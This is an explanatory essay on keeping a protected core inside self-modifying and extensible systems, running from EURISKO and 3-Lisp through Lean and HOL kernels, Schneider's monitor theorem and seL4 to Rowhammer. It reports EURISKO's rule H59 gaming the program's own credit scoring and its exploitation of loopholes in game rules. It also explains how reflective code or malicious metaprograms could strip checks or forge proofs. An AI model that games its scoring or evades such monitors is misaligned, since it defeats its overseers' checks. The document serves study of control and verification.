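Lenat never released EURISKO's source code, and in later decades he said he had not kept a copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer known as White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found both AM and EURISKO in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected the files until Lenat died. In *EURISKO*, another programmer, seveno4, published an almost unchanged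 copy that runs on a revived version of the original Lisp system.

The recovery has not settled how well the protected level worked. Neither programmer identifies the protected code or says whether the surviving copy dates from before or after Lenat added it. Someone who found the code could learn what it contained and how the system enforced the protection. Testing the protection would take longer, because H59 emerged while EURISKO was continually changing its own rules. An investigator would have to run the program for a long time and watch for rules that inflated their worth in other ways.

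### Doubts about EURISKO's achievements

EURISKO is best known for winning a 1981 national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. Most players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns, but EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a different design.

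EURISKO spent 1,300 hours of computing time designing and testing fleets. After about every 12 of those hours, Lenat reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, but added that neither could have won without the other.

He also acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes rather than principles of naval warfare. For example, the rules reduced the crew of a damaged ship to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and didn't affect fighting ability. The same kind of search had also produced H59, which exploited EURISKO's own scoring.

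Others have doubted that the program was as impressive as its reputation. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody had reproduced the results. It says that EURISKO may have been like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. A 2013 post on the same forum, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suggests that the victory shows more about Traveller than about EURISKO. Perhaps any program that simulated enough battles would have found a winning fleet. Lenat's own account lends this some support, since he thought that most of the battles were tactically trivial and that fleet design decided them.

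Critics made similar complaints about AM. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called it a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed. Ken Haase of MIT did reimplement parts of both programs. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he found that the heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers could work only once, because it could not process the concepts it produced. Haase also thought Lenat had supplied part of the discovery himself by recognizing what AM had found and naming it "Numbers".

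These criticisms matter less for H59, because adding its name to a list requires little insight. But the story depends on Lenat's own account, and Johnson's version does not independently confirm it.

### 3-Lisp and its tower of interpreters

Greiner and Lenat built EURISKO on a language called RLL, which contained a description of itself. It had units for reading a slot, for writing to one and for the top level of control. According to the 1980 project notes, the running code was a stored translation of these units, so editing a unit changed the system's behaviour to match.

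Brian Cantwell Smith, a doctoral student at MIT, developed a general account of reflection in his dissertation, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). Reflection is a program's ability to inspect and change its own structure or interpreter while it runs. An interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out.

Smith argued that reflection requires a causal connection between a program and its description of itself. Changing the description must change the program's behaviour, and the description must stay accurate as the program runs. A comment in source code has no such connection, because rewriting it does not affect the program.

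Smith designed a language, 3-Lisp, to show how this could work. At any moment, its interpreter needs three things:

- the expression it is working on
- the environment, a table of the variables and their current values
- the continuation, a record of what to do with the result

Suppose x is 5, and a program applies a procedure f to x and adds 1 to the result. Normally, the interpreter looks up x, passes 5 to f and adds 1 to whatever f returns. But if f is a reflective procedure, the interpreter gives it the text "x", the environment and the continuation. The body of f then runs as though it were part of the interpreter. It can look up x and pass 5 to the continuation, which adds 1 as usual. It can also change x to 7 in the environment, or discard the continuation so that the addition never happens.

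In 3-Lisp, each interpreter is written in 3-Lisp and runs on another interpreter above it, forming an infinite series called a reflective tower. A reflective procedure runs one level above the code that called it, and can call another reflective procedure to go one level higher.

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but it doesn't have to, because all the interpreters above a certain level do the same standard things. In 1984, Jim des Rivières and Smith described how an implementation could create a level only when a program first needed it. The program behaves as if the whole tower had been there from the start.

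The implementation is an ordinary program that 3-Lisp code cannot change. A reflective procedure works with the 3-Lisp description of the interpreter, and the implementation makes the program behave as that description requires. If a programmer put a permission check in one of the tower's interpreters, code could reflect to that level and remove it. Code could not remove a check in the implementation beneath the tower, but Smith's implementation contained none. Like von Neumann's control circuits, it fixed how the machine carried out instructions without restricting what programs used them for.

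### Wand's result and what it means for invariants

Lisp's fexprs already gave programs a more limited way to examine code. A fexpr is a procedure that receives the text of its arguments instead of their values. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* notes that both programs made heavy use of fexprs and self-modifying code. In *The Theory of Fexprs Is Trivial* (1998), the computer scientist Mitchell Wand examined how fexprs affect reasoning about programs.

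Programmers and compilers often replace one piece of code with another that does the same job. To define when this is safe, theorists imagine a program C with a gap in it, and write C[M] for the program with the expression M in the gap. Two expressions, M and N, are contextually equivalent if:

for every C, C[M] finishes if and only if C[N] finishes.

This definition covers more than whether a program finishes, because if C can detect any difference between M and N, a programmer can make C stop for one and run forever for the other.

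In most languages, "2 + 2" and "4" are equivalent. But a fexpr could distinguish them by counting the symbols in its argument, three in the first and one in the second. Wand added a simple facility for inspecting code to the lambda calculus, a small mathematical language closely related to Lisp. He proved that two expressions were then contextually equivalent, meaning that swapping one for the other would not affect any program, only if they were identical apart from the names of their internal variables.

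This makes it harder to prove invariants, which are properties that stay true as long as a program runs. In the mail program, one invariant might be that the scores always match what the user did with the messages. A programmer would normally prove this by considering what each procedure does to the scores. If someone replaced a procedure with a faster one that did the same thing, the proof would still apply.

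If other code has unrestricted access to a program's text, it might behave differently when part of the program is replaced, even if the replacement returns the same values. The programmer would then have to check the rest of the program again. A system that often rewrote itself would need a new check after every rewrite, unless a proof covered all the changes it could make. Gödel machines, a later theoretical design, would change their own code only after proving that the change was beneficial.

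Wand's result requires only the ability to read code, so making a goal module read-only would not avoid the problem. If an engineer replaced the module with a faster version that gave every outcome the same score as the original did, an agent that could read the module's text might still behave differently.

Despite this result, programmers can still reason about a particular program that uses fexprs if they know its full text. John Shutt's 2010 dissertation at Worcester Polytechnic Institute also showed that a language could have fexprs and still keep many useful equivalences. The difficulty in Wand's language came from letting programs inspect everything. Shutt's design separates expressions that a program can inspect from expressions that the system is evaluating.

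### Metaobject protocols and mirrors

Other language designers gave programs narrower access. *The Art of the Metaobject Protocol* (1991), by Gregor Kiczales, Jim des Rivières and Daniel Bobrow, describes one approach for Common Lisp's object system. Every object in that system belongs to a class, which determines what data the object contains and how it behaves. Each class is also an object, called a metaobject, and a program can change how a class works by creating a new kind of metaobject.

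Suppose a programmer wants to log each time the mail program reads a score. The programmer defines a new kind of class, writes a new version of the procedure that reads data from its objects, and uses this kind of class for scores. Other classes work as before. The protocol specifies which procedures programmers can extend in this way. It also prohibits redefining the standard procedures or extending them in ways that would alter the standard classes, so other code can still rely on those classes.

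These limits are rules for programmers who want their code to work on any Common Lisp system, and a particular system might not enforce them. They help careful programmers avoid interfering with each other's work, but they would not restrain an automatic search such as EURISKO's, which tries whatever the system allows.

The protocol also needs a fixed implementation underneath. The procedures that control how classes work depend on classes, so looking up one of these procedures could require another such lookup, and so on forever. Kiczales and colleagues avoided this by having the implementation handle certain standard cases directly. As in 3-Lisp, a system that described itself in circular terms needed a non-circular program to run it.

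Gilad Bracha and David Ungar set out a stricter approach in *Mirrors* (2004), drawing partly on Self, a language Ungar helped create. In many languages, any code that can use an object can also inspect its class and structure. Java's reflection works this way, and it later played a part in attacks on Java's security. In Bracha and Ungar's design, a program can examine or change an object's structure only through a separate object, called a mirror.

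A designer can therefore decide which code gets a mirror and what each mirror can do. One mirror might let a debugging tool read a program's structure but not change it, and a finished product might include no mirrors. If the language offers no other way to inspect code, a procedure without a mirror cannot detect whether another procedure has been replaced with an equivalent one. This restores much of the ordinary reasoning that Wand's result rules out. The code that provides mirrors, and the language implementation that prevents inspection without them, then belong to the trusted computing base.

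Mirrors could have kept EURISKO's rules away from Lenat's safeguards, but they would not have stopped H59, which only had to add its name to a list of discoverers stored as ordinary data. Preventing this would have required a separate restriction on which rules could write to the list, or a check that each rule named there had contributed to the discovery.

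## 1979 to 2026: proof checkers built around a small trusted kernel

A proof checker is a program that verifies mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Its designers face a version of Lenat's problem with EURISKO, because users want to add their own programs for finding proofs, but a mistake in one of those programs must not make the checker accept a false theorem. Proof checkers are the strongest working example of a protected core inside a system that anyone can extend, and their developers have published both failures and successes.

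Robin Milner developed the original LCF, a proof-checking program, at Stanford University in 1972, as Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL*. At the University of Edinburgh, he designed a programming language called ML for its successor, Edinburgh LCF, which he and two colleagues described in a 1979 book. Every value in ML has a type, such as number or text, and a programmer can define an abstract type, whose values only a fixed set of functions can create. Edinburgh LCF had an abstract type for theorems, and the functions that created theorems were the logic's rules of inference. These functions formed the kernel. ML checked types before running a program, so it rejected any program that used a piece of text as a theorem.

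The name LCF now covers any proof checker built around a small trusted kernel, according to the University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL*. The programs that search for proofs can be arbitrarily complicated, but they have to turn any proof they find into calls to the kernel.

### A derivation in six calls

Three kernel functions are enough for a short example:

- ASSUME takes any statement and returns it as a theorem that rests on itself as an assumption.
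- MP takes a theorem "p implies q" and a theorem "p", and returns the theorem "q". The result rests on the assumptions of both.
- DISCH takes a statement p and a theorem "q", and returns "p implies q". It removes p from the assumptions, because p is now a condition in the theorem.

Suppose a search program wants to show that A implies C, given that A implies B and B implies C.

| Call | Theorem returned | Assumptions |
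|---|---|---|
| 1. ASSUME "A implies B" | A implies B | A implies B |
| 2. ASSUME "B implies C" | B implies C | B implies C |
| 3. ASSUME "A" | A | A |
| 4. MP on 1 and 3 | B | A implies B; A |
| 5. MP on 2 and 4 | C | A implies B; B implies C; A |
| 6. DISCH "A" on 5 | A implies C | A implies B; B implies C |

If the program skips call 4 and applies MP to theorems 2 and 3, MP compares "B" with "A" and returns an error because they differ. The program cannot quietly drop an assumption either, because the kernel has no function that does so. The result is the same whether the program found the right calls through insight or by trying millions of combinations. The system does not need to store the steps, because only the kernel can create a value of the theorem type.

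### HOL Light and its host language

John Harrison began HOL Light in the 1990s. Its kernel is one of the smallest in wide use, with about 400 lines of code, roughly a hundredth as many as ring 0 of Multics. A person can read that much code closely, so it nearly meets the Anderson panel's size requirement for a reference monitor.

But the kernel depends on its programming language to enforce the theorem type. HOL Light is written in OCaml, a descendant of ML, and OCaml had two weaknesses. Older versions let programs change the characters of a piece of text in place. HOL Light stored the names of mathematical constants as text, so code outside the kernel could change a name inside an existing theorem, and with it what the theorem appeared to state. Later versions of OCaml made text unchangeable by default. OCaml also has a function that makes the compiler treat a value as if it had a different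 type, so a program can present something as a theorem even though the kernel never created it. A careful mathematician is unlikely to have trouble with either weakness, but a search like EURISKO's could run into them.

The language and its compiler are therefore part of the trusted computing base. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof checker Isabelle, recommends HOL Light to people who care most about soundness, meaning that a system proves only true statements. For the greatest assurance, he points to Candle, a verified version of HOL Light (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*).

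### Milawa, a checker that replaces itself

The kernel of an LCF system never changes, so every proof must be broken down into the same tiny steps, even if there are millions of them. Milawa, which Jared Davis completed at the University of Texas at Austin in 2009, can instead replace its own checker with one that accepts proofs with larger steps.

A user can extend Milawa's original checker, A, by writing a new checker, B, that accepts, for example, a long chain of substitutions as a single step. Milawa switches to B only after A has checked a proof that every formula B accepts can also be proved using A's rules. B can then check a similar proof about a third checker, C, and so on. The last checker in Davis's series is a complete theorem prover, which can search for proofs as well as check them. He used it in advance to find the proofs about all the earlier checkers and write them out in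 a form A could read. These proofs contained about 13,000 theorems and filled 8 gigabytes.

Thompson's altered compiler also built its own successors, but nothing tested whether each new copy did only what its source described. Milawa tests every new checker, and the test works because the standard is fixed. The new checkers are faster, but they can prove only formulas that A's rules can prove.

The whole series still depends on A and on the Lisp system that runs it. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis used a separate proof checker, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 2,000 lines of Lisp in its kernel follow that logic. They combined this with an earlier proof about a Lisp system of 7,500 lines of machine code. The combined result covers everything from the logic down to the x86 instructions, but still relies on trusting HOL4 and the hardware.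 They needed an outside system because there are limits on what a system can prove about its own soundness. The same limits later troubled theorists of self-changing agents.

### Lean and programs that share its memory

Most of the best-known AI proofs of 2026 use Lean, a proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Lean keeps a complete record of each proof, called a proof term. Untrusted code turns what a user writes into a proof term, and the kernel checks that the term proves the stated theorem. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that this suits AI because the kernel does not need to trust whatever wrote the proof.

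Lean users can also write metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file and can build proofs automatically. They run in the same process as the kernel and share its memory, with no hardware boundary like the one between Multics's rings. A malicious metaprogram can therefore alter the kernel's data, so a message that Lean has accepted a theorem is good evidence only if the author was honest. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest proof attempts and for ones that may be meant to mislead.

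The remedy is to save the proof terms to a file and check them in a fresh process that doesn't run the author's metaprograms beside the kernel. A tool called Comparator also guards against changes to the theorem's statement. The person who wants the proof writes the theorem in one file, without a proof, and the author supplies a second file with the same theorem and a proof of it, which Comparator processes in a sandbox. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the sandbox must hold, the kernel must be correct, and the person checking must control the first file and everything it imports. That person also must not have compiled the author's file beforehand, because doing so could have changed the theorem they were asking for.

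### Faults found in 2026

Developers had found very few serious faults in Lean's kernel before 2026, when the number rose sharply. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) attributes the rise to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. In July, for example, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a fault that let a malicious metaprogram get a bogus proof of any statement accepted. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the attack worked only from inside the kernel's own process, where such programs already had "other, blunter, ways" to cheat. A separate re-check would therefore have caught the bogus proof.

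A more serious fault emerged on July 25, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel rewrites some complicated definitions into simpler ones before checking them. This rewriting could drop a part that the rest of the definition never used, so the kernel never checked that part. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. The Lean developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a report of the fault.

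This time a separate re-check did not help, because the fault was in the kernel's logic and the saved proof still contained the bad expression. The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another language. Nanoda examined the part that Lean's kernel missed, but the week-old copy used for the test had an unrelated fault, and the disproof relied on both faults.

Some people proposed restricting metaprograms so that nobody could submit such a definition. De Moura called this misguided, since an attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly or modify its memory. A kernel has to reject bad input itself, just as a Multics gate had to check its callers' requests. Paulson thinks Lean's kernel contains too much, because systems like HOL Light build complicated definitions outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, and a mistake there cannot make the logic inconsistent.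 He also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI security system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can help, but not how often one would catch a false proof in ordinary use, because the mistakes were found by deliberately searching for faults.

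A small kernel also doesn't protect against faults in the software beneath it. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct. The kernel's rules were sound, but Lean's function for extracting part of a string was faulty.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that re-checks a project with all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz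 disproof. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so relying on it still requires some trust in that older kernel.

The proof does not cover the compiler and supporting software that con-leche relies on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and then proved that the Rust version follows the same checking method. As with Wheeler's second compiler, the same fault is unlikely to occur in both languages' tools. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November, mathematicians turned to con-leche to check it.

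Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. That is reassuring about the agents people have used so far, but checkers still need to withstand such attempts, because the same models can find the faults.

### Why proofs suit a fixed core

This design works because "valid proof" has an exact definition and checking a proof is fast. Finding a proof can take years, but con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line main library, in about 100 seconds using eight threads. The kernel compares each step with a short list of rules. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or require predicting what will happen if the kernel accepts it. If the kernel rejects a good proof, the author can fill in more detail and try again.

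A goal module would rarely have these advantages. Suppose an agent had to prove that sending an email would serve its user's goals. Someone would first have to define those goals exactly enough for a machine to apply them. The proof would also need assumptions about how the recipient would react. A kernel could confirm that the conclusion followed from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions were true.

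The kernel also does not control which theorems a search program tries to prove, so the program could produce true but useless theorems for years without breaking any of the kernel's rules.

### The statement and the intention

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, and about 45% came with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends asking four questions about such code:

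1. Does the theorem in the code match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the accepted axioms? An extra axiom could simply assume the result.
4. Does a second kernel agree?

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem its author had in mind. The post gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to 0 makes the statement false. Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept its proof.

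For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

Comparing statements can take a lot of effort. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false. Compiling a proof can also be hard. The same author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof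 of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

A written argument can be wrong even when a Lean proof of the same statement is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, so the successful check did not show that the original argument was correct. They found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. One written estimate uses four extra derivatives of a function,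 while the closest Lean version needs five. The Lean code establishes the theorem, but readers still have to check the written argument.

Paulson argued for readable formal proofs partly because a reader may spot a wrong definition when the steps of a proof do not go as expected (*The De Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, 2022). Adding more kernels doesn't catch this kind of error. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland used the Xena Project's questions to check 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 of the site's descriptions claimed more than the files proved.

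## 1989 to 2026: verified kernels and the hardware beneath them

Proof checkers can verify software as well as mathematics. In 2009 a team in Australia used one to prove that seL4, an operating system kernel, did exactly what its specification required. The Anderson panel had wanted this kind of proof in 1972. In the years between, theorists had worked out which rules a kernel could enforce at all.

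### What a kernel can prevent

In *Kernels for Safety?* (1989), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, asked whether kernels designed to keep secrets could also prevent accidents. He concluded that a kernel can guarantee that certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something wrong, will not occur. The guarantee does not cover faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something necessary.

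Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, states the guarantee formally. Let P be a rule about what the system does. The kernel maintains P if:

for every sequence α of operations, P(α) is true.

The sequences include operations by software outside the kernel, in any order, so nobody has to trust that software. But this works only if P refers solely to things the kernel controls and nothing that happens outside the kernel can make P false.

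Ammann designed a kernel for traffic lights to test the idea. When two directions conflict, at least one of their lights must be red. A light must stay yellow for a set time before it turns red, and all conflicting lights must have been red for a set time before it turns green. The rest of the controller, which deals with traffic sensors, network messages and emergency vehicles, can request any change, and the kernel refuses the ones that break a rule. These rules don't ensure that traffic moves, because a controller could keep every light red forever without breaking them.

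The kernel also cannot prevent a short circuit from lighting two conflicting greens. Traffic lights already have a separate device that monitors the signals themselves and switches them to flashing if they conflict. However, this device applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds at every junction, while the kernel enforces the timings specified for each one. If an engineer has specified four seconds of yellow and two of red, the device allows a total of five seconds, but the kernel requires all six.

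*Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, a University of Virginia dissertation, describes trials of safety kernels on a medical device and a research reactor. It reports that the kernels could enforce a significant set of rules, all directly related to how the devices operated.

### Schneider's theorem

Fred Schneider of Cornell University generalized Rushby's argument to any mechanism that monitors a program as it runs and stops it before it breaks a rule. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, defined an execution as the finite or infinite sequence of steps a program takes on one run. He showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

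1. The policy judges each execution on its own, without comparing it with other things the program might have done.
2. Once a finite history has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every execution that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Theorists call a policy of this kind, such as "never write to this file", a safety property. Any write breaks the rule after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo the violation. A monitor can therefore check each step and stop the program just before it writes to the file. The monitor's designers still have to identify every operation that could change the file. Schneider describes the same difficulty with a rule against sending messages after reading a file, because a large program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure.

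"Act in the user's interest" fails all three conditions. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight. Whether the agent chose well depends partly on what would have happened if it had chosen another flight, which is a different execution. Buying an expensive ticket early may look like a mistake until fares rise. If the agent keeps searching without booking, there may be no moment at which it has definitely failed, because it could still book one at the next step.

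A designer could replace the vague instruction with stricter rules, such as a spending limit of $500, which a monitor can enforce. A deadline is harder to enforce. "Book a flight by Friday" is a safety property, because anyone can tell on Friday night whether the agent has broken it. But a monitor can only stop the agent, and the deadline would still pass without a booking. Schneider found the same problem with rules that limit how many seconds a user can wait for a resource. A monitor could enforce a limit measured in program steps by halting the program before it reached the limit, although the user would still be waiting.

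Halting a program never breaks a rule that a monitor can enforce, so the easiest way to satisfy any set of such rules is to do nothing. Some later monitors can also insert their own actions, which lets them enforce more policies. But to ensure that a user gets a good flight, for example, such a monitor would need a way to choose the flight, and its designer would still have to solve that problem within the monitor.

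The theorem sets an upper limit on what monitors can do. To reach it, a monitor must be tamperproof and observe every relevant step, as the Anderson panel required, and must also be able to stop the program.

### Rewriting a program before it runs

Another approach is to change an untrusted program before running it. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compared this with monitoring in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). They required a rewriter to turn every program into one that satisfies the policy. If the original already satisfied it, the new version also had to behave equivalently.

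One example is a folder containing a secret file, with the policy that a program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this policy, because one run does not reveal what the program would have done without the file. A rewriter can enforce it without determining whether the program would react to the file. It changes the program so that the secret file is missing from any list of the folder's contents. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

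Hamlen and colleagues proved that no rewriter can both ensure that a program eventually stops on at least one input and preserve the inputs on which acceptable programs stop. In another of their proofs, the rewriter enforces a policy by replacing every program it receives with a fixed program known to satisfy the policy. This would work for "act in the user's interest" only if someone had already written a program that did so.

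### Whether a permission can leak

Schneider's monitor is safe only while the program has no permission to change it. But permissions change as people share files and create new ones, so designers want to know whether a program could ever gain a permission it lacks now. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

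Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that object. A fixed set of commands can change the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying rows and columns. A command may check that certain rights are present before it makes any changes. For example, one command lets Sam create a file called Data and become its owner, and another lets him, as owner, give Joe the right to read it. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it.

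Some leaks are intended, like the one that lets Joe read the file. It is hard to tell whether a long series of permitted commands could produce an unintended one. Harrison and colleagues showed that the table can imitate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row of the table, the symbol on it becomes a right, and ownership links each square to the next. The commands reproduce the machine's moves, and a particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine whether every Turing machine will reach that state, so none can predict every leak.

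Despite this result, it can still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where each command performs only one operation, but they thought these systems were too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in a proof about how hard these simple cases are. The correction does not affect the main theorem.

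A designer who wanted to protect a goal module could choose commands that never grant permission to write to it. It would then be obvious that no series of those commands could grant that permission. This reasoning depends on the set of commands staying fixed. If an agent could add commands, someone would have to analyse the system again after each addition.

### How the seL4 team proved its kernel correct

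seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. File systems and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, give its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly in the processor's instructions. That was about a fifth of the size of ring 0 of Multics in 1974.

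Programs on seL4 use capabilities, protected tokens that each identify one object and what the holder may do with it. Capabilities also address the ledger problem from Multics, in which a program asked a more privileged routine to write to a file that the program could not change itself. On seL4, the program would have to supply a capability for the file with its request, and it would not have one.

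The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, a more detailed version that includes the data structures and algorithms, and the C code that runs. Using the proof checker Isabelle/HOL, they proved that each lower level does only what the level above it allows, so people can learn how the kernel behaves by studying the specification instead of the code.

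About 80% of the properties the team proved concerned invariants, conditions that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, the kernel keeps lists of programs waiting to run, and each entry points to the entries before and after it. The team had to show that every kernel function keeps these links correct, including functions that have nothing to do with the lists.

The seL4 team completed the kernel's proof on 29 July 2009. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, reports in *seL4* (2026) that the proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and 200,000 lines for about 8,500 lines of C. He estimates that this cost no more than building highly reliable software by traditional methods. But verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work.

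Because a kernel can correctly implement a bad specification, the team also proved that the specification can enforce rules about which programs may change data, learn information or use resources. They then used automatic tools to check that the compiled kernel matches the C code. This check would fail if the compiler secretly added instructions, as Thompson's did, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

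The seL4 proofs now exceed a million lines. In 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, developers completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors by proving that the kernel prevents programs from learning information without permission. They also proved the correctness of a RISC-V version that limits how much processor time each program can use. The verified versions still run on only one processor core, while most modern computers have several.

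Manufacturers use seL4 in some electric cars and military systems. In 2021 a US defence research agency invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone protected by seL4. None succeeded, though their failure is weaker evidence of seL4's security than the proof is.

### What the proof assumes

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs apply.

| Subject | Assumption |
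|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct. |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel properly and put it in a valid initial state. |
| Hardware | The processor and memory work as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with them. |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages these correctly, and they do not otherwise affect its behaviour. |
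| The kernel's own use of memory | The team identified all the conditions needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs. The proof checker cannot confirm that the list is complete. |
| Devices | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel. |
| Information leaks | The model includes every route by which secrets could escape. This applies only to the confidentiality proof, and the Foundation knows it to be false. |

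The Foundation argues that a list like this helps because people can concentrate on a few small, specific risks instead of thousands of lines of code. It also warns that the assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof.

This proved accurate in July 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two faults that affected verified versions of the kernel. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough permissions could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer available. The cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The other fault could let one program overwrite another's value when the processor switched between them. Both faults were in parts of the kernel that the proofs had assumed were correct.

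The crash had been possible in every earlier version. Four months before, Heiser had written that the verification ruled out kernel crashes, though he noted that it depended on assumptions. A third fault was worse because it let a program run its own instructions with the kernel's privileges, but it affected only unverified versions. After July, the developers audited more of the code that the proofs do not cover. They thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems fixed in the next release.

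### Memory that changes without a write

Heiser warns that if someone can make the hardware misbehave, "all bets are off". One of his examples is Rowhammer, an effect in ordinary memory chips. These chips store each bit as an electric charge that leaks away and needs regular renewal. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory disturbs the rows beside it and may change a bit there before the chip renews its charge. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported producing such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

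A permission check cannot prevent this, because the program accesses only memory it is allowed to use, and no instruction writes to the bit that changes. In Schneider's terms, the monitor fails because it cannot observe the event that breaks the rule. The damaged bit might belong to the protected core or to the tables that record which memory each program may change. In 2015, Google researchers showed that a program could use errors in those tables to gain the kernel's privileges.

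Neural networks are also vulnerable, because their learned weights are numbers in memory. In a common 16-bit format, five of the bits set a number's scale. If a weight is 0.01, changing the highest of those five bits from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 65,536, to about 655. That one weight can then overwhelm the others in the calculation.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto produced Rowhammer errors in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. In the worst case among several image-classification networks they tested, one changed bit reduced a network's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which detects and repairs most isolated errors but uses some memory and can slow the processor.

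In 2026, the Toronto group and other researchers went further by changing bits in the tables that graphics processors use to find data in memory. This let an ordinary program take control of the graphics memory and, in some cases, the whole computer.

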